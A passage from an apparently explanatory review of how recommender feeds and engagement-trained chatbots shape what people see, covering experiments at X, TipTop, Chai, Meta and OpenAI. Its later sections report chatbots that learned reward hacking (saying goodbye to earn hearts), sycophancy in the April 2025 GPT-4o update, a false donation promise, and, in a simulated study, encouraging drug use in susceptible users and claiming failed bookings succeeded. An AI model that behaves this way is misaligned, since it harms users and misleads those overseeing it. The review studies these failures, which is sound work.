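| Followed at least one conservative account | 11.7%, against 8.0% | 10.0%, against 9.8%, not significant |

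Switching the algorithm on made people more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, and to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. It did not change which party they identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side. Switching it off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. This comparison had three times as many participants, so a small sample can't explain the lack of a significant effect.

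Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed people more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations, and it led some of them to follow conservative activists. Among participants who started on the chronological feed, some were switched to the algorithm. At the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not switched. A chronological feed doesn't rank posts by predicted interest, so the extra posts must have come from the accounts they followed. They would have kept seeing these posts if they had gone back to the chronological feed.

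Earlier experiments in which people left Facebook fit this account. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Deactivation removes posts from followed accounts, which a chronological feed still shows.

But the X experiment tested switching the algorithm on and switching it off in different people, and nobody did both. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and used X more often. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found the asymmetry, but they accept that people who choose a chronological feed might also differ in personality, for example in wanting more control, and so react differently to the same posts. The evidence on followed accounts is also thin. It comes from only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed, and the difference in the table is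 between slightly more than 30 people who followed a conservative account in one group and slightly more than 20 in the other.

The experiment doesn't show that the algorithm narrowed what people saw, either. Conservative posts made up 9.3 per cent of the political posts in Democrats' algorithmic feeds and 5.4 per cent in their chronological feeds, so the algorithm made their exposure slightly less one-sided. The shift in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents. People may also follow a new account because they have just discovered it, rather than because their tastes have changed. Someone might have followed the same activist years earlier if she had come across him.

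The asymmetry also weakens the conclusion from TipTop. Its users rarely follow one another, so followed accounts can't explain much there. But Kalra, like Guess and colleagues, switched an algorithm off for people who were already using it. If the personalised feed had shaped their tastes before the experiment, those tastes could look as stable in her results as ones they had always had.

### Deliberate exploration

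TipTop normally puts a small proportion of random posts in people's feeds to learn about their interests. The random feed took this to an extreme, and people spent a third less time on the platform. On the Chinese platform, boosting a single video increased engagement. Exploration can therefore raise or lower engagement, depending on how much of it there is and how well the new items suit the user. In Su and colleagues' experiment, exploration also helped more videos reach a large audience.

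Kalra used her model to simulate partly random feeds for people with a strong interest in toxic posts. When 60 per cent of the feed was random, they shared fewer toxic posts mainly because toxic posts made up a smaller proportion of what they shared. At 80 per cent or more, the main reason was that they used the platform less. These thresholds depend on the model's assumption that tastes are fixed, and no platform has tested them.

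Luo and colleagues suggest that companies could use temporary campaigns to find interests their systems have missed. These campaigns would not necessarily broaden what people watch. Ana's viewing broadens if a boosted choir video leads her app to add choirs to her usual mix, but if the app detects that she will watch choirs all evening, it may show her little else. Luo and colleagues report how the proportions of different categories changed, but not whether each person's viewing became more varied.

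### Measuring taste directly

These experiments measured viewing, sharing, followed accounts and political opinions. None measured taste by giving people the same open and equal choice before the feed changed and again after it was restored.

To measure taste, researchers could show people a page with equal numbers of videos from every genre and keep their choices out of the recommender's training data. Ana would see this page before her month of chess, just after it and several months later, as would a comparison group whose feeds never changed. For a random half of the treated users, the platform would also remove the new follows and reset the recommender's profiles. If Ana and others in that half still chose more chess from the page than the comparison group did, neither the follows nor the profiles could be the direct cause.

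Even then, researchers would need to find out whether Ana had learned to like chess or had discovered that she already liked it. They would also need to look at all her choices together, because someone who becomes keener on one type of content, such as toxic posts, celebrity videos or conservative accounts, may remain just as interested in everything else.

The experiments also tracked behaviour for at most eight weeks after a feed had returned to normal, too short a time to detect the gradual drift in many models of changing taste, or the slow boredom in Knight's model. Most participants had already used a personalised feed before the experiments began. To find out whether such a feed shapes taste from the start, researchers would have to recruit people before they first use one and withhold personalisation from some of them for months or years.

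## How chatbots are trained on engagement and retention

A company that wants people to use its chatbot more can change what the chatbot writes. Developers usually do this with a reward model, a second model that predicts which response people will prefer or how they will react to a response. They use its scores to pick the chatbot's replies, or to train the chatbot to write replies that score higher. The result depends heavily on what the reward model predicts, which may range from a paid annotator's opinion to whether the user sends another message.

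### Choosing the reply that keeps people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company turned its users' behaviour into training data without asking anyone to rate replies by hand. In the simplest version, if a user stopped writing, the chatbot's last reply counted as unengaging and all the earlier ones as engaging. Another version counted a reply as bad if the user pressed the button to get a different one.

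The chatbot stayed the same. For each message it wrote four candidate replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score. Suppose Ben tells a character that he is going to bed. One candidate wishes him good night and another promises a story about something in the attic. A reward model trained on whether conversations continue would probably give the story a higher score, even if Ben needs the sleep.

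Irvine and colleagues gave separate groups of new users chatbots with different reward models, or with none, and followed them for 30 days. They measured retention as the share of users who used the app on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for another reply | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
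| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 users would come back without a reward model, a rise of 30.3 per cent means that about 13 would come back with one.

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that a longer session doesn't always mean a more satisfied user. But the retention figures are uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points either way. The reward model trained to avoid requests for another reply also did not reduce those requests more than the others did, so it is unclear why it worked. The paper still contains placeholders for some numbers, which is a reason for caution about its exact figures.

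### How Meta trains its characters

CharacterFlywheel, Meta's system for social chatbots, relies mainly on annotators rather than users' behaviour. It powers characters that people can create and share. Nie and colleagues built 15 versions from Llama 3.1, Meta's general language model. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight followed about a month apart.

Each cycle starts with a sample of conversations between users and the current version. Filters remove conversations that raise privacy or safety problems, and a program drops messages that closely resemble others. No character can supply more than 3 per cent of the sample, so a few popular ones can't dominate the training data.

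Trained annotators then read a character's description and the conversation so far, and choose the more engaging of two replies. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite some poor replies.

Nie and colleagues use these comparisons to train a preference model, which gives each reply a score. It follows the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the gap between two scores into the probability that one option beats the other. Training tries to minimise a number called the loss:

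loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the character's description and the conversation so far, y₁ is the reply the annotator chose, y₂ is the one she rejected, and r is the score. σ converts the difference between the two replies' scores into the predicted probability that she would choose y₁.

Suppose Ben says he has had a bad day, and the annotator prefers "What happened?" to "I'm sorry to hear that." If the model scores the question 1.5 and the sympathy 0.5, the gap is 1, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the question is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training raises the question's score relative to the sympathy's in both cases, but the gradient with respect to the gap is almost three times as large in the second.

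If three in four annotators prefer the question, the loss is lowest when the gap is about 1.1, which gives a probability of 0.75. The scores therefore still reflect the disagreement of a quarter of annotators. But a chatbot trained only to get the highest score would ask the question every time, much as the greedy recommender showed Ana only the genre she slightly preferred. Meta's training penalises the chatbot for moving too far from a reference version, which should limit this effect.

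The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two replies in the same conversation, so scores from different conversations are not comparable. Nie and colleagues first tried to select difficult conversations for further training by picking those with low scores. But longer conversations scored lower on average, and the selection contained four times too many role-play and romantic chats. They now pick the conversations where the scores of alternative replies vary most.

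The preference model also predicts annotators' preferences only roughly. The latest one that Nie and colleagues tested agreed with annotators on about 75 per cent of comparisons from existing conversations and 65 per cent from live chats. Each earlier model agreed with annotators on only 50 to 55 per cent of comparisons from live chats collected after its training data, where guessing would give 50 per cent. People disagree about what is engaging, and the conversations keep changing, so Meta retrains the preference model regularly.

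### What Meta optimised

Separate models predict how users will react to a reply, such as whether they will send another message within ten minutes or give it a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues found these predictions too easy to exploit when used directly as rewards. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so a chatbot could earn a higher score through flattery. They also tend to give it to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, which favours wordy answers over useful questions.

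Meta therefore gives these signals a smaller role. It first generates several candidate replies to each message and keeps the best one, if its score is high enough, as an example for the chatbot to imitate. It ranks the candidates partly by the predicted chances that the user will send another message and that they will give a thumbs-up. Meta then runs a smaller round of training to fix safety and style problems, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes its own replies and the preference model's scores serve as the reward.

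| Stage | What counts as success | Period considered |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing example replies | Predicted annotator preference, plus predicted continuation and thumbs-up | One reply |
| Reinforcement learning | Predicted annotator preference | One reply |
| Comparing versions on users | Days of use and amount of use | Seven days |

Nie and colleagues used week-long engagement to judge new versions of the chatbot and to choose between training methods, although the training itself did not directly reward it. For example, they switched reinforcement learning methods after the new one raised one engagement measure by 1.52 per cent in a test. In Krueger and colleagues' simulations, this kind of selection favoured systems that influence their own future.

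Nie and colleagues also trained two chatbots from the same starting point, one on conversations with the latest version of the chatbot and the other on older conversations. Users engaged 10.6 per cent more deeply with the first. Meta therefore has a reason, as recommender companies do, to train on new user data soon after collecting it.

### What the seven-day tests found

Meta tests each new version by randomly assigning some users to it and others to the current one, then comparing their behaviour over a week. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user engages with the chatbots. Engagement depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engage at all. The report's appendix suggests that this amount is the number of messages they send.

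Suppose that, in one week, 40 of 100 users each chat on two days and send 30 messages. Breadth is 80 user-days out of 700, or 11.4 per cent, and depth is 30 messages per active user. If a new version also leads ten of the other 60 users to send five messages each on one day, breadth rises to 12.9 per cent but depth falls to 25, although nobody sends fewer messages than before. Depth therefore has the same selection problem as the variety of podcasts among Spotify listeners.

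| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.38% | +3.52% |
| V9 | +1.73% | +1.38% |
| V10 | +2.09% | +3.8% |
| V11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| V13 | +2.12% | +19.4% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| V15 | +0.41% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions beat the baseline. This is true for breadth and depth separately, but only six versions improved on both, and the largest gains in breadth and depth came from different versions. On each measure, five of the seven gains were statistically significant.

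Some of the gains came from new features. V9 let users request images, which alone raised breadth by 1.7 per cent, nearly all of that version's gain. V10 let the chatbot decide when to send an image. The chatbots also improved in ways users would probably welcome. Between V2 and V8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent, as judged by a language model. Higher engagement could reflect better conversations, a stronger temptation to continue, or both.

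V12 failed even though the preference model rated it highly. In conversations from user traffic, the model rated V12's reply above its predecessor's 70.7 per cent of the time, the highest rate for any version. In conversations with internal testers, the rate was only 43.7 per cent. Nie and colleagues conclude that V12 had overfitted, meaning that it had learned to score well with the preference model in ways that did not carry over to real use.

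They now treat a large difference between the two figures as a warning, and recommend keeping both below 65 per cent. They write that later versions stayed within this limit, but their results show 68.1 per cent for V14, which had the largest gain in breadth. One clear failure is too little evidence to set a precise limit, and the difference between the two figures may be a more useful warning.

Other safeguards target style and safety. Staff track emojis, stock phrases and reply length, since training can exaggerate these. In one experiment they hid emojis from the preference model, yet the average number per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages. Automatic filters block unsafe messages, and each version must pass tests in which people try to provoke harmful replies. None of the measures that Nie and colleagues list tracks whether users become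 dependent on the chatbots or talk about a narrower range of subjects.

A week is also too short to measure long-run retention. People may use a new version more because it is new, or tire of it after a month. Total engagement grew over the nine months after launch, but Nie and colleagues say this was not entirely due to the models.

### Rewarding hearts

Another team at Meta put users' reactions directly into the reward (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). They worked on Meta AI, the company's general assistant, where users can add a heart to a reply. They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to retention. Users who gave hearts to a 10 percentage point higher share of replies on the first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. This doesn't prove that a chatbot that earns more hearts will bring people back,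 because contented users may both give more hearts and return more often.

Han and colleagues trained three versions with identical rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the predicted chance of a heart. They then tested each version on at least a million user messages.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
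| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users rarely give hearts, and the 28 per cent rise took the rate from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbots became more cheerful, but they also learned to say goodbye, because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every reply, even when the user showed no sign of leaving. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

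Chai's reward for continuing a conversation would have discouraged those goodbyes, so two signals that both seem to indicate engagement can train opposite behaviour. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because of their link with retention. They report how their changes affected hearts but not whether more people came back, so that link remains untested.

### Training on simulated users

The Meta systems score one reply at a time. In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) instead trained chatbots on how a conversation ended. They used a language model to play the user, because nobody can replay the same conversation with a real person and try a different reply. The chatbot proposed three replies at a turn, the program simulated how the conversation might continue after each one, and training favoured the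 replies that more often led to a successful ending.

In emotional-support conversations, success meant that the simulated user had expressed all her negative thoughts and feelings. In conversations about charity, it depended on how much she agreed to donate, up to $2. Neither definition included long use or a return visit. Training raised the success rate for emotional support from 64 to 80 per cent and the average donation from $0.58 to $1.29. The conversations stayed about the same length, so a chatbot can get better at producing a particular reaction without taking more of the user's time.

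Most of this evidence comes from simulated users, and the chatbot may have learned to please them without becoming better with people. Five people also used the emotional-support chatbots for a week. On a scale of 1 to 10, their willingness to use the chatbot again averaged 7.6 for the trained version and 7.0 for the original, but these averages come from only 19 conversations.

This method risks rewarding false claims. In one example from the charity training data, training favoured a reply in which the chatbot said it would donate $2 and asked whether the user would do the same. The chatbot had no money to give, but the claim could make a donation more likely. Other experiments have found that training on user feedback can teach chatbots to manipulate the most susceptible users.

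### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem affected ChatGPT users in April 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model ChatGPT then used. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

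The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data. In the company's early assessment, these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

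OpenAI did not publish a test of the same update without the thumbs data, so outsiders cannot tell how much that data contributed. A thumbs-up is a direct expression of approval, so the episode does not show that OpenAI trained the model to increase time spent or return visits.

Before release, OpenAI's automatic tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The user trial measured ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model went too far in pleasing users. The release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems. Several expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response and released it.

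By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even if user trials looked good. It planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight and to offer some models to volunteers first. These changes address the decision that went wrong in April, but long-term satisfaction is much harder to measure than a thumbs-up, and the company did not explain how it would measure it.

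### What companies say about time and return visits

Three months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) stated that the company does not aim to hold people's attention. OpenAI said it cares more about whether users did what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions and said it had changed how it uses feedback.

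But OpenAI does track whether people return each day, week or month, which it treats as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. It also hopes that satisfied users will subscribe for the long term. A count of return visits can include both people who return because the chatbot helps them at work and people who return because they now depend on its reassurance.

OpenAI does not say whether return visits affect how it trains models or which ones it releases. In its account of the GPT-4o update, it lists patterns of use among the results it examines before a release, so engagement could influence which version it releases even if no training reward includes it. The company's statement on optimisation dates from August 2025 and may not describe how it trains its current models.

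Companies that build social chatbots have stated different aims. Nie and colleagues at Meta aim to increase both the breadth and depth of engagement, and describe entertainment and social connection as purposes of the product. Irvine and colleagues at Chai call engagement the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot, and assume that people who enjoy a conversation will stay longer and come back. If that assumption holds, the company and its users want the same thing. But in Chai's own experiment, the chatbot with the longest conversations did not bring the most people back.

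## What changes when the system writes the content

Ana's video app can only choose among existing videos. Instagram's recommender similarly ranks public posts that people have already made, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*. A chatbot instead writes each reply for the person who asked, which changes every part of the feedback loop.

| Part of the loop | Recommender | Chatbot |
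|---|---|---|
| Supply | A catalogue of existing items | Any text the model can write |
| Adaptation to the user | Retraining and an updated record of behaviour | The conversation so far and any stored memories |
| Evidence about the user | Mostly clicks, watch time and skips | Mostly what the user writes, including about herself |
| Source of the content | Many creators | One model |

A recommender's model can change more often than a chatbot's. ByteDance's Monolith updates its parameters about once a minute, while Meta released new versions of its social chatbots about a month apart. But a chatbot can adapt without retraining, because earlier messages are part of its input. If a user mentions a divorce in one message, the next reply can take it into account, and a memory feature can carry the detail into later conversations.

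Recommenders are also starting to use what people say. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) announces that Facebook users can describe what they want to see in their own words, and that their recommendations will change within the same session. Ana could tell such a system about her choir, which her video app never detected. The announcement gives no figures on whether this makes feeds more or less varied. But Facebook still has to find existing posts that match the description, and many different people make those posts.

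### Closer fit, and agreement as well as topic

A catalogue limits how narrow a feed can become. Suppose Ana's app has 40 videos about rye sourdough and she watches ten a day. After four days, the app has to repeat videos or show her something else. A chatbot could keep writing about rye sourdough for years. It could also combine interests that no single video covers, for example by writing a recipe for a loaf that fits her small oven and that she can sell at the choir's cake sale. This precision is often why people find chatbots useful, so a close fit isn't bad in itself.

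In the simulations by Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, exploration could stop users' interests from drifting without limit if the system also had a steady supply of new items. A chatbot can always produce new text, but that text can repeat an old idea in different words. New text therefore gives much less protection than new items did in that model.

A chatbot can also change its tone and how much it agrees with the user. A recommender can replace one political video with another, but it can't edit what the presenter says. Suppose Ben discusses the same ten topics with a chatbot equally often all year. In January it supports his opinion in half of its replies and disagrees in the other half, and by December it supports him in all of them. The entropy of his topics is 3.32 bits in both months, but the entropy of the chatbot's stance has fallen from 1 bit to 0. His exposure to other opinions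 has narrowed, although a study that measured only topics would find no change.

Exposure and consumption are also harder to separate in a chat. A video app shows Ana many videos and records which ones she skips. A chatbot usually gives her one reply, and the company can't tell from the log which other reply she would have preferred.

### Training on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns when its training rewards users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot to write more replies like those that earned approval and fewer like those that didn't. They then collected new conversations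 with the updated chatbot and repeated the process.

In one setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them to give in. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When users asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme opinions.

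The researchers had designed these users to reward bad replies, so it is not very surprising that the chatbot learned to give them. In a more informative second experiment, only 2 per cent of the users who described a temptation rewarded encouragement to give in to it, while the rest preferred sensible advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2 per cent and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It distinguished them by their background descriptions, in which susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when these users were not described as gullible.

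Even such a small group can affect what a chatbot learns. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of sensible advice and two approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that treats everyone alike can please at most 98 users, but one that tells the two groups apart can please all 100. Training therefore favours telling them apart, though a company tracking average approval would see only a small improvement.

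The two susceptible users would hear only one side of a question about their own lives, which narrows what they are exposed to. The experiment can't show whether their tastes or opinions would change, because each of these conversations was a single message and reply. It does show that a chatbot can learn to target people without planning over many turns, unlike the recommenders that deliberately changed their users' preferences. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, it became unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm.

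Safeguards only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the chatbot encouraging harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of travelling instead. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often did not change after training on user feedback. In the experiment where 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original.

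All the users were simulated, partly because an experiment with real people could have harmed them. Williams and colleagues found the same kind of harmful behaviour when they repeated the training with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. These models date from 2024 and are much less capable than today's best, so the results show that rewarding approval can produce targeted harm, but they don't measure how often current chatbots cause it. OpenAI noticed within days that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users in general, but a chatbot that flattered only one user in fifty would be harder to catch.

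### What to measure when there are no items

Researchers can count the genres Ana watches, but a conversation isn't divided into items, so they first have to turn the text into something they can count or compare. They also have to decide whose text to use. The chatbot's replies show what users are exposed to, while the users' messages show what they ask about and say.

One substitute is the spread of embeddings, computed for texts instead of songs. Another is the entropy of topics, after a program has sorted the messages by topic. The entropy depends heavily on how the program sorts them, as it did in the study of Washington Post readers. To look for homogenisation, researchers can also compare different people's conversations, for example by computing the Jaccard similarity of their topics.

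Finally, researchers can test whether people's stated opinions drift over time. This comes closest to what many people worry about, but a change in wording may look like a change of mind. If Ben starts to write "there are arguments on both sides", he may have become less certain or may only have picked up the chatbot's phrasing. None of these methods measures taste, and neither do the methods used for lists of items.

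### Does everyone get the same answer?

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) uses embeddings to compare chatbots' answers to requests with no single right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang, Chai and colleagues selected 100 requests from real conversations and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times. They calculated the average cosine similarity (maximum 1) between answers to the same request.

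The average similarity between answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Two models in the Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison exaggerates the similarity. Two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format, so they will score well above unrelated texts even if their ideas differ. The researchers paired answers from the original study that met the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief as metaphors for time. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they identified the ideas.

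Between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of ordinary pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to make answers more varied. The answers were therefore more alike than answers with different ideas would be, but two answers can score above 0.8 without containing the same idea. Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as a guide to the scale rather than a matched baseline.

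To look at ideas more directly, Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 mostly newer models and had a language model label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the metaphors. If two people each asked a randomly chosen model from this group for a metaphor about time, both would get a river about 65 per cent of the time. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects the researchers tested.

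However, people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, and neither study measured how often people do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but left them out because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

Better instructions can make answers more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, the embeddings spread out and the most common idea became less dominant. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, so the wider spread may have come partly from more varied wording. The researchers don't consider any other measure ready to replace embeddings. Language models used as judges tend to favour text like their own, word counts capture style more than content, and human judges can't read millions of answers.

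These studies compare many answers at a single point in time, so they are evidence of homogenisation, not of whether one user's exposure narrows over months. They also don't show that training on engagement caused the similarity. Another result from Jiang and colleagues suggests one way a reward model might contribute to the similarity. They collected 25 human ratings of each of 750 answers and found that reward models matched the average rating less well when people disagreed or liked the answers about equally. If a reward model consistently scores one of two equally good answers higher, training will favour that answer for everybody.

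### A loop between a model and its users

A recommender adapts to each person, but companies mostly train a chatbot on feedback from all its users together. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that a whole population could therefore converge on the same beliefs. The chatbot learns what people think and repeats it, and people treat the repetition as independent confirmation. The next version then learns from their increased confidence.

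Their mathematical model has one chatbot and N − 1 users trying to estimate a number, such as the average temperature in a city. Each user keeps taking her own imprecise measurements. The chatbot gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the chatbot's belief a weight of λ₂. Users don't talk to one another.

Suppose each user's belief starts with a weight of 1. The chatbot combines the beliefs into one with a weight of (N − 1)λ₁. Each user then multiplies this by λ₂ and adds it to her own evidence. After one round trip, the old beliefs return with a weight of

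(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

If this number is above 1, the weight of the recycled beliefs grows exponentially, while a user's own measurements add only a fixed amount each time. With 100 users and both λs at 0.12, the number is 1.44, and after ten round trips the original beliefs have 38 times their initial weight. Early errors outweigh the new evidence, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. If the number is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the right answer.

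For a chatbot with millions of users, even tiny values of λ would exceed the threshold. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people may trust each member of a large group less, so having many users does not by itself guarantee lock-in. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the chatbot learns from sources other than its users. Because it concerns beliefs that can be true or false, it doesn't directly apply to preferences, such as a taste for baking videos.

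The researchers also simulated the loop with language models playing 100 people and an authority they consulted. The people began with opinions from a Reddit forum on four questions, including whether a shrinking population is good for future generations. In each round, the authority combined everyone's opinions into a statement, and the people revised their opinions after reading it. Another model then placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four questions, the opinions ended up close together near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9.

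Some convergence was almost inevitable, since the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no outside evidence. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, played both the authority and every person, so its biases may have affected the result. Some statements became more cautious instead of changing sides, and how often this happened depended on the language model used. The added caution again makes it hard to tell a change of mind from a change in wording.

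### Evidence from real chat logs

For evidence from real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. A program extracted concepts from the users' messages and arranged them in a tree, grouping specific concepts into broader clusters. The main analysis covers concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

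Their main measure, lineage diversity, depends on how far apart pairs of concepts are in the tree:

D = 1 − log(average of T / Tᵤᵥ) / log T

T is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and Tᵤᵥ is the size of the smallest cluster that contains both concepts in a random pair. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, D is 1 if the smallest shared cluster is always the whole tree, 0.5 if it always has 100 concepts, and 0 if the two concepts in every pair are identical.

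The average gives a lot of weight to exact repeats. If only 1 per cent of pairs are identical and the rest are unrelated, D is again about 0.5. A few people sending the same request many times could therefore make the whole collection look much less varied. Qiu and colleagues removed almost 98,000 conversations with widely repeated openings, which should reduce this problem.

Over the year, lineage diversity for these value-related concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues then examined three dates when the website switched one of the models to a newer version. If training on recent human data reinforces people's ideas, the trend in diversity should turn downwards on those dates. By their main measure, it did all three times.

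Results on other measures were less consistent. The table shows the results for the last GPT-3.5 update and for the most active 1 per cent of users, whom the researchers followed across updates. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the updates made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Trend after the last GPT-3.5 update | Active users after updates |
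|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity | Down, p < 0.05 | Down, p = 0.07 |
| Diversity based on depth in the tree | Down, p = 0.41 | Down, p = 0.98 |
| Topic entropy | Up, p = 0.06 | Down, p < 0.05 |
| Average difference in topics between conversations | Down, p = 0.63 | Down, p < 0.05 |

Following the same people makes it less likely that a change in who used the website caused the fall. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its recent training data. If its answers were more alike, people's follow-up messages would mention more of the same concepts, even if the model had learned nothing from its users. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call their evidence preliminary. They suggest that chatbot companies run randomised experiments, which could separate these explanations.

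### Feeds of generated video

Video apps can also fill their feeds with generated content. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) describes a feed of short AI-generated videos in the Meta AI app, where people can make their own videos or remix others'. According to Neowin's *meta launches vibes video feed for ai generated content because why not*, they can also rate a video "Good" or "Bad", and the feed becomes more personalised as they watch.

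Vibes therefore still chooses from a catalogue of videos that people asked an AI model to make. It does not generate a new video for each viewer, as a chatbot writes a new reply for each user. AI makes the catalogue easier to fill, but Ana's feed would still depend on what other people had thought to make.

*Meta's Testing a Standalone AI Video App* (Social Media Today) reports that Meta was testing a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico in February 2026. *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app* (Kumari, 2026) notes that the company had not shared exact usage numbers. According to a later Meta help page, Vibes has its own app and website, though not in every country.

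OpenAI introduced its rival app, Sora, in September 2025 along with a new video model, in *Sora 2 is here* (2025). iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months* describes a feed like TikTok's, in which people could also make videos with the faces of users who allowed it. Downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February. OpenAI announced the closure in March 2026, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), and the product has been unavailable since 26 April. The company gave no reason at first, but Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, attributes the closure to the amount of computing power Sora used.

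These reports describe features, downloads and problems such as deepfakes, but not how varied each person's viewing was. Researchers could measure variety more easily in these feeds than with a chatbot, because the feeds consist of separate videos. They would need to account for remixes, since otherwise a video of a skating dog and nine remixes of it would be counted as ten different videos.

### How a chatbot could widen what people meet

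A chatbot can answer questions about almost any subject, which could broaden people's interests. A recommender has little data on a choral work that few of its users have played, but a chatbot can discuss the work if its training text covered it. The MovieLens and Netflix studies suggested that people are more likely to try something unfamiliar if they have a reason to think they will enjoy it. A chatbot can give Ana that reason by explaining which choral works might suit someone who likes film music and what to listen for in them. It can also give her the best arguments against her opinion.

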